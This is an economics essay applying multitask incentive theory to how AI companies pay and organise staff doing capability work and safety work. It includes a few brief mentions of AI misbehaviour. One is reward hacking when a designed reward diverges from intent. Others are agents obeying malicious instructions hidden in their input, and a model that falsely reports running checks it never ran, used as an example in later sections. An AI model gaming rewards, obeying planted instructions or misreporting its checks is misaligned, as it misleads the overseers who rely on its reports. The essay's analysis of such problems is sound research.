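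The condition that researchers have no preference between the tasks is harder to meet. Many people become AI researchers because they enjoy making models more capable. If the burden of work depends only on total hours, even a slight preference for capability work would lead a salaried researcher to spend her whole week on it, just as a bonus would. Removing the bonus would then leave the safety work undone unless her manager could see how she spent her time.

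A fixed salary also gives a researcher little reason to work beyond what she enjoys. Holmström and Milgrom argue that firms make up for weak incentives with rules. In their example, an employer can let a salesperson on commission attend to personal business during working hours, because the commission gives her a reason to return to work. A bureaucrat on a fixed wage lacks that incentive, so the employer restricts what else he can do. An AI company could similarly bar staff from starting new capability experiments during the week of a safety review. This would remove the competing task for a few days without requiring anyone to measure the review's quality.

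Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the theory to AI systems. The AI system is the worker, and the incentive is the reward signal that its designers use to train it. Designers of a self-driving car can easily reward it for arriving quickly, but they struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. They may therefore have to reward speed less than they could, and should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note an apparent difference from employment, which is that a human worker arrives with interests of her own, whereas an AI system's goal comes from its designers. With an AI system, a conflict arises when the reward the designers wrote differs from what they wanted. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* also treats the AI system as the worker.

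### How well the assumptions fit research teams

A researcher's tolerance for risk would not protect the safety work. The one-task formula relies on people disliking risk, and a well-paid researcher with ample savings may not mind an uncertain bonus. But the table above leaves risk out entirely, and safety effort still falls to zero. Tolerance for risk makes the problem worse, because the employer has less reason to limit the bonus.

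The model also assumes that pay rises in a straight line with results. Holmström and Milgrom had shown in an earlier paper that, under certain conditions, such pay is best if the worker can watch her results come in and adjust her effort. Georgiadis illustrates why with a salesperson who earns a lump sum for meeting a quarterly quota. Once he has met it, he has no incentive to keep selling, and if he falls too far behind, he gives up. If each sale earns the same amount, he always has the same reason to make another.

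Promotions work more like the quota. Suppose the researcher in the table gets no bonus but wins a promotion if her capability effort reaches 1. With m and γ both at 0.5, reaching that level would mean giving up safety work. The extra effort and lost satisfaction would leave her worse off by 0.625. If the promotion is worth 0.6 to her, she ignores it and does as much safety work as before, but if it is worth 0.65, she drops safety work completely. Two colleagues who value the promotion almost equally could therefore behave in opposite ways, and a company that looked only at the average might miss this.

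A company cannot bring b down to zero by abolishing bonuses. Holmström argues that people work to impress those who will decide their future pay and status, and concentrate on whatever is most visible. This creates much the same multitask problem as bonuses do. Firms can weaken this motive by basing raises and promotions partly on seniority. But an AI company cannot control what rival employers notice, so a researcher who hopes for an outside offer would still want a result that recruiters can see. Georgiadis describes a model in which people work inefficiently hard early in their careers, while employers are still learning how able they are, and not hard enough later. If that holds in AI companies, the newest researchers would feel the strongest pull towards capability work.

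Timing is a more serious weakness. Holmström and Milgrom consider their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, but it may take longer than that to find out whether a safeguard works. In principle, the company could wait for the evidence, and Holmström's theory implies that pay should depend on late information if it reveals something new about what the worker did. He thinks executives may still be allowed to sell their shares too soon. But waiting doesn't help if the company can no longer tell whose work the evidence reflects.

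Economists have done little to extend the multitask model to settings where events unfold over time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) includes what its author believes is the first such version. An investor hires an entrepreneur to solve a problem, cannot observe what she is working on, and pays her a bonus if she succeeds. The bonus works because both can see a success, so the model fits capability work better than safety work.

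The results depend most on the assumption that capability and safety work are substitutes, because a capability bonus reduces safety work only if γ is positive. Holmström's example of safety losing out to a competing task is BP before its Gulf of Mexico oil spill. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, which he considers one likely cause of the spill among several. Successful exploration was easy to measure, while strict compliance with the safety rules was hard to monitor. Slightly delaying repairs to a backup system would have seemed to carry very little risk, so staff under pressure could easily put them off.

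Some models of AI companies start from the same trade-off. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, for example, capability and safety research compete for shares of a company's computing power. This is a fair description of chips but a less accurate one of researchers, because someone who spends a month studying how a model fails may also learn how to improve it.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that improvements in capability and safety appear to be only partly correlated. An agent's ability to use its tools correctly is largely separate from its tendency to obey malicious instructions hidden in its input. The review also reports that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability by much more than general capability gains would predict. A company therefore shouldn't expect capability work to deliver enough safety as a by-product.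 But these findings concern the results of the work, while γ concerns the effort, and two tasks with unrelated results can still compete for the same person's time.

γ probably also depends on the length of the period. Over a year, a researcher's safety work may give her tools and knowledge that speed up her capability work, which would make the two complements. In the last week before a release, she has no time to benefit from the tools or knowledge, and any hour she spends on one kind of work is taken from the other. A company could check this by comparing the length of its safety audits just before capability deadlines and at quieter times. If the audits get shorter as a deadline approaches, a larger bonus for meeting the deadline would probably make them shorter still.

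## Can a company rely on researchers who already care about safety?

The researcher in the last section's table stopped doing safety work when the capability bonus reached the full value of her results. If she had cared more about safety, with m at 0.9 instead of 0.5, she would still have put 0.53 units of effort into it. So a company that cannot measure safety work might look for people who would do it anyway. Economists call the willingness to do a task for its own sake "intrinsic motivation". It can lead people to do safety work that the company can't measure, but the company has to find people who have it, keep them, and accept that they may disagree with its leaders about what is safe.

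### Motivation in place of a bonus

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model organisations such as schools, hospitals and charities, where many people care about the organisation's purpose, or mission. A worker's project either succeeds or fails, and her effort e is the probability that it succeeds. The effort costs her e²/2. A success is worth v to the employer, who pays her a bonus b for it, and it gives her satisfaction worth m. She therefore chooses e = b + m. The employer cannot see her effort and cannot pay her less than a minimum wage, which is zero here for simplicity. If she has no better offer elsewhere, the best bonus is

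b = (v − m)/2

or nothing at all if m is larger than v.

Suppose v is 0.6. Someone who works only for money (m = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. Someone with m = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40 percent of the time. The employer pays the motivated worker less for each success and gets more successes. A comparison of such organisations could therefore find the lowest effort where bonuses are highest, even though a higher bonus makes any one person work harder.

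Motivation also depends on whether the worker and the employer agree about the mission. Two AI researchers who care about safety might disagree about what it requires. One might want to stop criminals from misusing AI, and the other to stop AI from deceiving its developers. In Besley and Ghatak's model, each would work harder for a company that shared her view, and a free labour market would match her with one. If a worker and an employer who disagree can settle the mission in advance, the best choice in Besley and Ghatak's example is halfway between their ideals. This compromise increases the worker's effort and reduces the bonus she needs, though hiring someone who agreed from the start would work better.

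Besley and Ghatak cite studies in which for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit ones do. Their model predicts this, but it would also happen if nonprofit hospitals pursued goals that were harder to measure.

### A research head who leans towards safety

A company can do better by appointing people who care more about safety than it does, rather than exactly as much. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) shows the benefit of such a mismatch when a manager divides a fixed resource, such as money or time, between two goals and the company can measure results better on one than on the other. In an example from an earlier draft of the paper, a product manager can improve a product's quality or cut its cost. If cost is easier to measure, the company should appoint someone who cares more about quality than it does, and pay her to cut costs.

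The following example applies Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model to a head of research who divides computing power between capability and safety projects. Chaigneau and Sahuguet do not discuss AI companies, and the numbers in the example are invented.

The company would normally like a share a* of its compute to go to capability, say 80 percent. If the actual share is a, the departure costs the company k(a − a*)²/2. The head has a preferred share of her own, α, and a departure from it costs her h(a − α)²/2. She also knows which projects look promising this quarter, and the company's leaders do not, so they cannot simply tell her how to divide the compute. They pay her b₁ for each unit of measured capability results and b₂ for each unit of measured safety results. She then chooses

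a = α + (b₁p₁ − b₂p₂)/h

where p₁ and p₂ are the amounts by which extra compute would raise the two measured results this quarter. Both average 1, and only she can see them.

On a fixed salary, she would choose α every quarter, whatever she knew about the projects. Bonuses make her use what she knows to raise the measured results. How much this helps depends on ρ₁ and ρ₂, the correlations between the measured and the real benefit of extra compute for capability and for safety. If ρ₁ is 0.9, a capability bonus mostly moves compute to where it is useful, but a safety bonus mostly moves it to whatever raises the safety score if ρ₂ is only 0.1.

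The company should therefore reward capability more strongly than safety. But this draws too much compute into capability on average, and a larger safety bonus would correct the average only by making the head chase a bad measure. Appointing a head with a lower α corrects it without that cost. If the real and measured benefits all vary equally, with a standard deviation of 1, the best α is

α = a* − (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/(3h + k)

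and the best bonus rates for a head with any given α are

b₁ = h(2ρ₁ + ρ₂ + k(a* − α))/(3(h + k))

b₂ = h(ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ − k(a* − α))/(3(h + k))

With h and k both at 4, the company should look for a head who would put 75 percent of the compute into capability if left to herself. The table compares her with a head who shares the company's preference. The last row shows the combined gain to the company and the head, compared with paying a like-minded head a fixed salary.

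| | Head who shares the company's preference | Head who leans towards safety |
|---|---|---|
| Capability share she prefers | 80% | 75% |
| Bonus rate for capability | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Bonus rate for safety | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Capability share she chooses, on average | 83% | 80% |
| Joint gain from bonuses | 0.038 | 0.041 |

The safety-leaning head gets a higher capability bonus because the bonus now draws her back towards the share the company wants, as well as making her respond to promising capability projects. Her own preference protects safety, so the company can rely less on the poor safety measure. In this example, her preference and the bonus's pull towards capability cancel exactly, and she puts an average of 80 percent into capability. Under Holmström and Milgrom's theory, the company would protect safety by weakening the capability bonus, but here it can strengthen the bonus because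 it has appointed a head who already leans towards safety.

A company that talks about safety but pays its research head mainly for capability may still be sincere. Chaigneau and Sahuguet make this argument about firms that promise environmental and social progress but pay their executives almost entirely for financial results, a practice one critic calls "window dressing". An outsider cannot tell from the pay contract alone whether the critic is right, and would also need to know what the executive would do without that contract.

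### When the argument for a biased head fails

If the head knows nothing useful that the company's leaders don't, the company should choose one who shares its preference. The leaders can then pay her a fixed salary and get the split between capability and safety work they want. The same holds if neither measure is related to real results, because the company should then pay no bonuses, and her preferences don't have to offset a pull towards capability. If both measures capture real results perfectly, bonuses can direct her work without relying on her preferences.

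Chaigneau and Sahuguet's remaining exception may matter most for AI companies. If a company can tell from one of the measures how the manager divided the resource, it can use that measure to correct the division directly, and again has no reason to want a biased manager. A company can log how many chips each project uses. If the logs showed exactly how much compute went to safety, the company could reward the head for that share. But many projects serve both safety and capability, and she may influence how her staff label them.

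The argument also depends on capability being much better measured than safety. If capability scores tracked real value less closely, with ρ₁ at 0.5, the best head would prefer a capability share of 77.5 percent, close to the company's 80.

The company could also easily appoint someone who leans too far. In the example, a head who prefers 70 percent is no better for the company than one who shares its preference, and a head who prefers 65 percent is worse. In the model, the company knows each candidate's preference, but a real company could hardly tell 75 percent from 65 in an interview, and candidates may say what they think it wants to hear. The strong capability bonus might also attract the wrong people. Chaigneau and Sahuguet raise this concern about hospitals, where pay for short-term results could appeal most to doctors who already prefer the treatments that produce them.

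A larger supply of safety-minded candidates would not necessarily help either. Chaigneau and Sahuguet give a numerical example of a market in which managers come to care more about the poorly measured goal. Total welfare falls by 3.45 percent and 71 percent of firms are worse off, because most of them end up with a manager whose preferences are further from their own.

### Biased people in narrow jobs

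Dividing the compute is a single decision, so the company cannot split that decision between people. Many other jobs can be split, which lets a company choose people whose bias suits a particular task. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that public officials should often be biased, some in favour of the people they deal with and some against them. Chaigneau and Sahuguet describe this as a solution through job design, in which people who are strongly motivated to do certain tasks work on a narrow set of them.

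The right bias for an employee depends on whether an accurate decision is good for the person it affects. The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* gives the example of a patient who wants heart surgery only if he needs it. A doctor who cares about him will therefore diagnose him carefully. But a tax cheat benefits if the inspector is careless. An inspector who sympathised with taxpayers would have less reason to investigate thoroughly, so the tax office should hire people who are somewhat hostile to them.

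A team that wants to release a model may, like the taxpayer, want approval whether or not it is deserved. In that case, a reviewer who cares about pleasing the team has little reason to look closely, and the company should prefer one who is suspicious of releases. The same suspicion would be a handicap in a research head, who has to value both capability and safety work. The reviewer does no capability work, so the company doesn't need to balance her bias with a capability bonus.

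### When rivals compete for talent

So far we have assumed that the company can choose its bonus rates freely. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) explains how competition for staff can prevent this. It uses an effort model like the one in the last section, in which people do the unmeasured task only because they care about it. It also assumes that some people are more talented at the measured task and that employers cannot tell who they are.

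Suppose the researchers are like the one in the last section's table, with m and γ both at 0.5. A unit of either kind of work is worth 1 to the company, and the best bonus rate is 0.5. For the same effort, a talented researcher's measured capability results are 0.3 higher than an ordinary researcher's. If companies could recognise talent, they would compete for talented researchers with higher salaries. The bonus rate would stay at 0.5 and nobody would do less safety work.

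But if they cannot recognise talent, ordinary researchers will apply for the high salary too. Companies therefore attract talented people with a higher bonus rate and a limited salary. Each increase in the rate is worth more to a talented researcher, because her results are better. Competition pushes the rate up until ordinary researchers no longer want the contract, which in this example happens at 0.8. A talented researcher then raises her capability effort from 0.33 to 0.73 and cuts her safety effort from 0.33 to 0.13. The joint gain from her effort falls from 0.67 to 0.61, so the rivalry is wasteful even before counting any harm to the public. (For this outcome to be stable, ordinary researchers must make up at least 57 percent of the market.)

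In the model, moderate competition works best, because a single dominant employer would set some bonus rates too low, to avoid sharing its gains with talented staff. If people differ only in how much they care about the unmeasured task, competition for them is beneficial or neutral. An AI company that tries to outbid its rivals for safety-minded researchers would therefore not set off the same escalation.

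Bénabou and Tirole cite good evidence that competition changes how firms pay. Cuñat and Guadalupe found that after two episodes of deregulation increased competition in American banking and finance, executives' variable pay rose, became more sensitive to performance, and partly replaced fixed pay. The evidence that people then neglect unmeasured work is weaker. In a 2013 survey of British and American financial staff, 26 percent said that pay plans at their companies gave employees an incentive to compromise ethical standards or break the law, including 31 percent of newer staff and 21 percent of veterans. But a securities law firm commissioned the survey, which recorded opinions, and newer staff may differ from veterans for reasons unrelated to pay.

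Scientific research is a closer comparison with AI companies. Retractions of scientific articles increased tenfold between 1977 and 2010, while the number of published articles grew by 44 percent. Three studies of retractions suggest that stronger rewards for researchers contributed. Closer checking could also have increased retractions, although Bénabou and Tirole point out that retractions for fabricated or falsified results grew faster than those for honest error.

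### High pay and pay tied to results

To tell whether this process is at work among AI researchers in 2025 and 2026, we need to know the conditions attached to their pay as well as the total. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a higher bonus rate changes how a worker divides her effort, but a higher fixed salary does not. A large signing payment, or a grant of shares that a researcher receives for staying four years, works mostly like a fixed salary. A grant that depends on next month's coding score affects how she spends the month, even if it is much smaller.

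Competition raises bonus rates more when rivals can't easily tell who is talented. A researcher with well-known papers and former colleagues at other companies has already shown her ability, so rivals can offer her a high salary without using a bonus to find out whether she is talented. If companies publish less of their research, rivals will find it harder to recognise talent, and the conditions for Bénabou and Tirole's escalation become more likely.

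A company might try to protect safety work by delaying part of everyone's pay until more evidence is available, but Bénabou and Tirole explain why it may delay too little. Each firm would like to defer more pay, but none can do so while the others compete for the same people. A cap on bonuses across the whole market could restore the best division of effort, unless firms found other ways to compete. In their slides on the paper, Bénabou and Tirole give examples such as more freedom to do outside consulting and easier terms for quitting. They find that a cap can leave everyone worse off if the substitute is less efficient than the bonus it replaces.

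### People who leave or disagree

Motivated people cost less to keep, as long as they believe in the mission. Suppose another employer offers the workers in Besley and Ghatak's example above a job worth 0.125 to them after accounting for their effort. The motivated worker now needs a bonus of 0.3 to stay, up from 0.2, and the unmotivated one needs 0.5. If the company then abandons the mission, the motivated worker will also need 0.5. Besley and Ghatak argue that when an outsider, such as a donor, imposes a change of mission, staff become less motivated and the organisation less productive.

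They also warn that staff who share a mission may resist changing it. In a safety team, this resistance could be useful if the company's leaders wanted to lower safety standards, but harmful if new evidence showed that the team was working on the wrong danger.

A safety-leaning research head is especially hard to replace because the company has built her pay around her preferences. If she leaves and her successor inherits the same contract but prefers an 80 percent capability share, as the company does, the average capability share rises to 85 percent and safety's share falls from 20 percent to 15. If the company had appointed the successor originally, it would have chosen lower capability bonuses and higher safety bonuses, and safety would have received about 17 percent. Because the contract itself hasn't changed, the company's leaders may not notice that it no longer produces the split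 they wanted.

Caring about safety also doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. If a researcher objects to a release, her manager may be unable to tell whether she has found a serious problem or just accepts less risk than the company does. Hiring volunteers for safety roles may not solve this. The 2004 draft of Prendergast's paper finds that, when applicants disagree strongly enough, a public office may attract both the people its leaders most want and the people they least want, while those in between stay away. A release review team might similarly attract both careful investigators and people who would oppose any release whatever the evidence.

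### Whether rewards weaken motivation

The models of motivation above treat how much a person cares as fixed. Besley and Ghatak acknowledge a rival view that explicit rewards can change intrinsic motivation. They trace it to Richard Titmuss (1970) and Bruno Frey (1997). If a safety bonus made a researcher feel that she was now checking models for the money, she might do fewer of the checks that earn no bonus. A company could then lose safety work by rewarding it, even if it measured that work reasonably well.

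Rewards could also lower a team's average motivation without changing how any member feels about the work. In the 2004 draft, stronger incentive pay makes each employee work harder but also attracts people who care less about the job, so average effort can fall. Good evidence shows that pay affects who works at a company. When the Safelite Glass Company replaced hourly wages with pay for each job done, its productivity rose by 44 percent. Edward Lazear's (2000) study, which Bénabou and Tirole cite, attributes half of that increase to changes in who joined and who left.

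Lazear found that measured productivity rose, but this does not show that the newcomers cared less about their work or that the people who stayed lost interest in it. A company that introduces a bonus for its safety team would need to check for both, by comparing its existing staff's unrewarded work before and after the change and by looking separately at what new recruits do when no bonus depends on it.

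## When is it better to give the two kinds of work to different people?

Even a researcher who cares a lot about safety has limited time, and she earns no capability bonus for the time she spends on an audit. A company can remove this conflict by giving the audit to someone else. Economists have argued that dividing work this way allows larger bonuses, makes people search harder for evidence, and helps employers judge each person's ability. All three arguments rely on assumptions that may not hold in an AI company, and dividing the work also has drawbacks.

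### A bonus for one researcher and a salary for the other

Take two researchers like the one in the earlier example with γ = 1 and m = 0.5, who finds both kinds of work equally tiring and does safety work that the company can't measure. If each does both kinds of work, a capability bonus rate above 0.5 would end the safety work. At a rate of 0.5, each puts in half a unit of effort, and if they split their time evenly, together they produce half a unit of each kind of work.

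Now suppose one of them does only capability work and the other only safety work. The capability researcher has no safety work to neglect, so the company can pay her the full value of her results (b = 1), and she puts in a whole unit of effort. The safety researcher gets a fixed salary and puts in half a unit because she cares about the work. The company gets as much safety work as before and twice as much capability work. The extra capability work is worth 0.5 and the cost of the extra effort is 0.375, so the net gain from separating the work is 0.125.

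The difference is larger if the researchers work only for money and the company has a perfect measure of capability work but a very noisy measure of safety work. In the earlier example with rσ² = 4, the company had to keep both bonus rates at 0.2, and two researchers would put in a total of 0.4 units of effort. If the company separates the jobs, the safety researcher's rate stays at 0.2, but the capability researcher's rate can rise to 1, and their total effort is 1.2 units.

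Holmström and Milgrom prove more generally that when an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers, the workers should never share responsibility for a task. Suppose two researchers share 20 tasks and each spends an hour on every one. Each researcher then needs a bonus for every task, so luck in all 20 performance measures affects each researcher's pay. If each instead takes ten tasks and spends two hours on each, they still work 20 hours each and every task still gets two hours, but luck in only ten measures affects each researcher's pay.

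Holmström and Milgrom also find that the employer should divide the tasks by how well it can measure them. The worker who gets the easily measured tasks should have a stronger incentive and more work than the worker who gets the rest. This keeps badly measured tasks out of the job with the strong incentive, where they would hold down the bonus for everything else.

The weakest premise is that the employer can separate the tasks. Holmström and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates this ability, since a factory worker may always be able to work faster by taking less care. Likewise, a researcher who assembles training data for a coding model decides, file by file, whether to look for leaked passwords. The company could ask a colleague to check the data afterwards, but it can't remove the researcher's temptation to hurry.

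The advice against sharing tasks is also open to dispute. Corts (2007) argues that a company may do better with teams even if it can measure each person's contribution. Joint accountability exposes each worker to more risk, but it gives the manager richer measures of performance, which can ease the multitask problem.

The result also depends on how strongly the two kinds of work compete for a researcher's effort. If γ is 0.5 instead of 1, two researchers who each do both kinds of work at a bonus rate of 0.625 together produce one unit of capability work and half a unit of safety work, the same as the separated pair. But their total cost of effort is 0.44, compared with 0.63 under separation, because variety makes the work less tiring. If the company needs half a unit of safety work in total, separation is better only when γ is above about 0.74.

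### Two people with opposed causes

Suppose a company is testing a new model with a few thousand users. It will release the model widely if it finds good evidence only in favour of release, and withdraw it if it finds good evidence only against release. If it finds both kinds or neither, it will continue the limited test.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that one person asked to look for both kinds of evidence will have a poor incentive to do so, because conflicting findings cancel out. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, works through an early version of the argument, which assumes that the employer can reward people only for the decision it reaches, not for the evidence behind it.

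Suppose a search for either kind of evidence takes a week and succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the researcher earns a bonus if the company either releases or withdraws the model. If she searches for only one kind, she has a 60 percent chance of the bonus. If she searches for both, she earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48 percent of the time. The second week of work lowers her chances, so no bonus is large enough to make her do it. The company can't solve this by also paying her when the limited test continues, because she could earn that money by doing nothing.

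If she looks only for evidence in favour of release, the company will release the model widely in 36 percent of cases even though a second search would have found evidence against doing so.

Two advocates would search for evidence on both sides. One earns a bonus only if the company releases the model widely, and the other only if it withdraws the model. Each has a 24 percent chance of finding evidence while her opponent finds none. If a week's search costs an advocate 1, a bonus of about 4.2 is just enough to make the search worthwhile. Tirole compares this arrangement to a court, where nobody expects the prosecutor or the defence lawyer to be impartial, and to a government in which one ministry represents industry and another the environment.

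Separation helps less when evidence is rare. If each search succeeds only 5 percent of the time, evidence from the two sides almost never cancels out, so the company can get one researcher to search both sides for an expected bonus of about 2.1, hardly more than the 2 it would pay two advocates. If each search succeeds 30 percent of the time, the single researcher's expected bonus is 3.5. Many safety investigations find nothing, so the argument for opposed advocates may be weak in those cases.

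The weakest premise is that the company can't reward the evidence itself. If it could pay about 1.7 for each sound finding, one researcher would search on both sides. Tirole says he overstates the case on this point, because people close to a decision will remember who argued well. A head of research who reads the reports can praise a careful finding even if it didn't change the decision. The argument therefore applies best when the people who decide on promotions see only whether the launch went ahead. However, *Advocates* may not need so strong a premise. *Partisan Advocates* allows pay to depend on the information an adviser provides as well as on the decision, and still finds that partisan advisers cost less than impartial ones.

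*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) points to another assumption, that the decision maker can commit in advance to payments that depend on the outcome. An AI company would have to promise its safety advocate a reward if a model was withdrawn, and then pay it just when the withdrawal was costing the company revenue.

Two advocates who search at the same time can also discourage each other. Once the other advocate has found evidence for release, the safety advocate can at best keep the model in its limited test, which earns her nothing. The company could pay her for that outcome too, but then she would sometimes be paid without searching. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, show that the employer can save money by having the advocates search in turn. The safety advocate would start once the case for release was complete,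 and her bonus would depend on what that case contained. Many European governments prepare budgets in this order, with the finance ministry looking for cuts after the other ministries have made their requests. But searching in turn delays the decision or, if the deadline is fixed, leaves each side less time to search. A safety review that comes last is also the easiest to shorten when a launch is running late.

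The contest may also be uneven. *Information gatekeepers* (2011) models two opponents who pay for evidence, and finds that when evidence becomes more expensive for one of them, she collects less and the other collects more. People who played the game in a laboratory behaved much as predicted, with mistakes in about 15 percent of cases. In an AI company, the case for release might rest on a quick benchmark, while the case against it requires running AI agents for days. The leaders would then see much more evidence for release than against it, even if the AI model was dangerous. They could offset this by giving the safety advocate more computing power than her opponent.

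### A reputation for one kind of work

Separation can also strengthen people's wish to impress future employers, which Holmström studies in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1998), Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole apply the same idea to government agencies and find that officials have stronger incentives when they specialise than when they pursue several missions.

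Tirole's lecture explains why with a simple model. In the model, the result of a task is the worker's ability multiplied by her effort, plus noise. Suppose a researcher spends a year on one task, and the result removes half of employers' uncertainty about her ability. If she divides the year equally between two tasks, each result reflects her ability half as strongly but contains as much noise as before. Together, the two results remove only a third of the uncertainty. In this example, the effect of a little extra effort on her expected future pay also falls by a third.

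A job that combines two tasks is unstable in this model too. Suppose employers expect researchers to divide their effort equally between capability and safety work, and therefore give both results equal weight. An hour of either then adds equally to a researcher's reputation, so even a slight preference for capability work would lead her to do nothing else. Once employers noticed this, they would have no reason to look at her safety results, and she would have even less reason to produce any. Tirole finds that the combined job can be stable if people show high ability mainly by succeeding at both tasks. A company might try to create this condition by promoting only those who had done well at both.

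Incentives are weaker still if employers don't know which task a researcher has concentrated on. If half the researchers in a company focus on safety and half on capability, and outsiders can't tell them apart, each researcher gets only part of the credit for a good result or the blame for a poor one. Job titles and professions can help by showing which task someone focuses on. Tirole suggests that lawyers at the American Federal Trade Commission stress the legal side of a case to impress law firms, while its economists stress the economic side to impress other economists. A researcher whose job is to audit models might similarly work to impress auditors at other companies.

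This argument still has supporters. *Socially responsible agencies* (2023) uses it to conclude that central banks should be asked to fight climate change only as a very last resort.

For safety work, the weakest premise is that somebody can see and judge the results. Tirole lists this among the conditions for career incentives to work. His model also has an equilibrium in which nobody expects a worker to put effort into a task. Employers then learn nothing about her ability from the results, so they ignore them and she makes no effort. A company could create a specialised safety job and end up in this equilibrium, with no one reading the reports. Greater openness might not fix this, because Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) find in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* that better information can either strengthen or weaken career incentives. For example, a researcher whose ability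 is already beyond doubt gains little from one more good result.

In *Multitask, Accountability, and Institutional Design*, Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita study a similar choice for voters, who can elect one leader for several tasks or a different leader for each. They find trade-offs, and the better arrangement depends on the conditions.

### What separation costs

When a company separates the jobs, more people have to learn the same things. Suppose two researchers work on two models. If each does all the work on one model, each has to learn only that model, but if one does the capability work on both and the other does the safety work on both, each has to learn both models. In the example with γ = 1, separation gained the company 0.125. The two extra rounds of learning would cancel that gain if each cost the company more than about 0.06.

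Advocates may also hide what they know. While collecting evidence for a release, the capability team may discover that the model sometimes invents the results of its checks. An impartial investigator would have some reason to report this, but an advocate for release has none. If the safety advocate finds the problem 60 percent of the time, nobody reports it the other 40 percent, even though the capability team knows about it. Tirole warns that this can also leave a company stuck with the status quo, because one side concealed the evidence against its own cause and the other found nothing.

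A single investigator isn't necessarily more honest. If the researcher in the release example could quietly discard a finding, she would willingly search on both sides, because her chance of a bonus would rise from 60 to 84 percent. But in 36 percent of cases she would find evidence on both sides and discard one of the findings. A company with either arrangement would therefore benefit from automatic, uneditable records of every test.

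Separation may also lower the standing of the safety job. Holmström and Milgrom advise giving the worker with the badly measured tasks a weaker incentive and less to do, which her colleagues could easily take as a sign that her job matters less. In the example with γ = 1, the capability researcher gains 0.5 from her bonus after subtracting her effort, while the safety researcher gains only 0.125 from her satisfaction. The company could make up the difference by paying the safety researcher 0.375 more in salary, but that would not give her a result to show other employers. Holmström and Milgrom's two workers are equally able, but real researchers differ, and the most able have the most to gain from a job whose results are easy to see. If they choose capability work for that reason, the safety team will have weaker researchers and less influence over decisions.

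The most serious drawback may be that capability researchers stop thinking about safety. In the two-researcher example, the capability researcher cares about safety as much as her colleague does, but she no longer does any safety work. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that agencies with a strong mission pay little attention to tasks outside it. According to Wilson, diplomats take little interest in embassy security, and admirals who made their names on aircraft carriers don't press for more minesweepers.

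A capability researcher always has some safety work that she can't hand over, such as mentioning an odd result that only she has seen. Whether she does it may depend on who else is responsible for safety. If she mainly wants the problem dealt with, and doesn't mind who does it, her motivation will fall once the company pays a colleague to deal with it. Suppose γ is 0.5 and her bonus rate is a modest 0.4. If creating the safety job reduces her motivation, m, from 0.5 to 0.2, her safety effort falls from 0.4 to zero. The company would then have to subtract that loss from whatever the new safety researcher produces, and it gains from the new researcher's findings only if the capability team acts on them.

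### When separation should win

In these models, the case for separating the jobs is clearest when the company can measure capability work well but safety work badly, and the two compete closely for the same hours. If it could measure both well, it could reward both in one job. If it could measure neither, it would have no strong capability bonus to draw effort away from safety work, although people might still search harder as advocates. The competition for hours is probably closest just before a release, so a company might separate the jobs during those weeks even if it combines them for the rest of the year.

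Holmström and Milgrom add that when luck tends to push both measures in the same direction, a worker with a bonus for each has an especially uncertain income, which is a reason to separate the jobs. A safety bonus tied to TruthfulQA would have this effect, because a stronger base model would tend to raise both a researcher's capability score and her safety score. On a benchmark where more capable models do worse, such as the test of dangerous biological knowledge, her gains on one measure would partly offset her losses on the other, so a combined job would be less risky for her.

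The company also has to be able to hand the work over without making it less useful. An audit of a finished model is a good candidate because someone who didn't train the model can do it, other auditors can judge its quality, and the company can give the auditor a manager who isn't responsible for the launch date. If the model has twice reported running checks that it never ran, a separate researcher can spend the week finding out why. But probably only the person who trained the model could have noticed the false reports, so noticing such problems has to stay part of her job.

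## When is it better to give both kinds of work to the same people?

If the person who trains a model has to watch for odd behaviour anyway, a company could give her the rest of the safety work too. She already knows the model, and nobody has to persuade her to read the safety findings, because they are her own. Some economists also argue that people can be easier to motivate in a job with several tasks than in several narrow jobs. None of these advantages is certain, and some depend on measures or promises that an AI company may not have.

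### What a researcher learns by training a model

Suppose the person who trained a model can find out in 10 hours why its output lists checks that it never ran. An equally able colleague who has never worked on the model needs 25 hours, because she first spends 15 learning how it works. Capability work on the model has reduced the time that safety work on it takes, so the two tasks are complements and γ in the earlier examples is negative.

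Giving both kinds of work to the same people is far better in that case. With m at 0.5 and γ at −0.5, two researchers who each do both kinds together produce one unit of capability work at a capability bonus rate of only 0.125. The last section's separated pair produced the same amount at a rate of 1. The researchers who do both also produce 1.5 units of safety work, compared with the separated pair's 0.5, at a lower total cost of effort (0.44 instead of 0.63).

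An employer can do better by giving two tasks to the same person even when the tasks compete a little, because it then has to compensate only that person for the risk in her pay. Kragl and Schöttner cite this 1994 result by the economist Hideshi Itoh in *Wage Floors, Imperfect Performance Measures, and Optimal Job Design*.

However, the saving in hours may be smaller than it looks. If the colleague audits five models of similar design, she spreads the 15 hours of learning over all of them, and each audit takes her 13 hours on average. The person who trained the model may also be less willing to report a fault that would delay her own launch. *Optimal Job Design and Information Elicitation* studies managers who rely on staff for information but cannot promise in advance how they will use it. In that setting, splitting a job among several people makes it easier to get honest information from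 them but harder to motivate their work.

To find out whether the tasks are complements, a company could plant known faults in several models, then ask people who had trained each model and equally able people who had not to look for them. If the first group found more faults per hour, capability work would have made the search easier. The company should also check the test logs for faults that someone saw but left out of their report. If people did more safety work when the reward for capability results went up, that would also suggest the tasks are complements.

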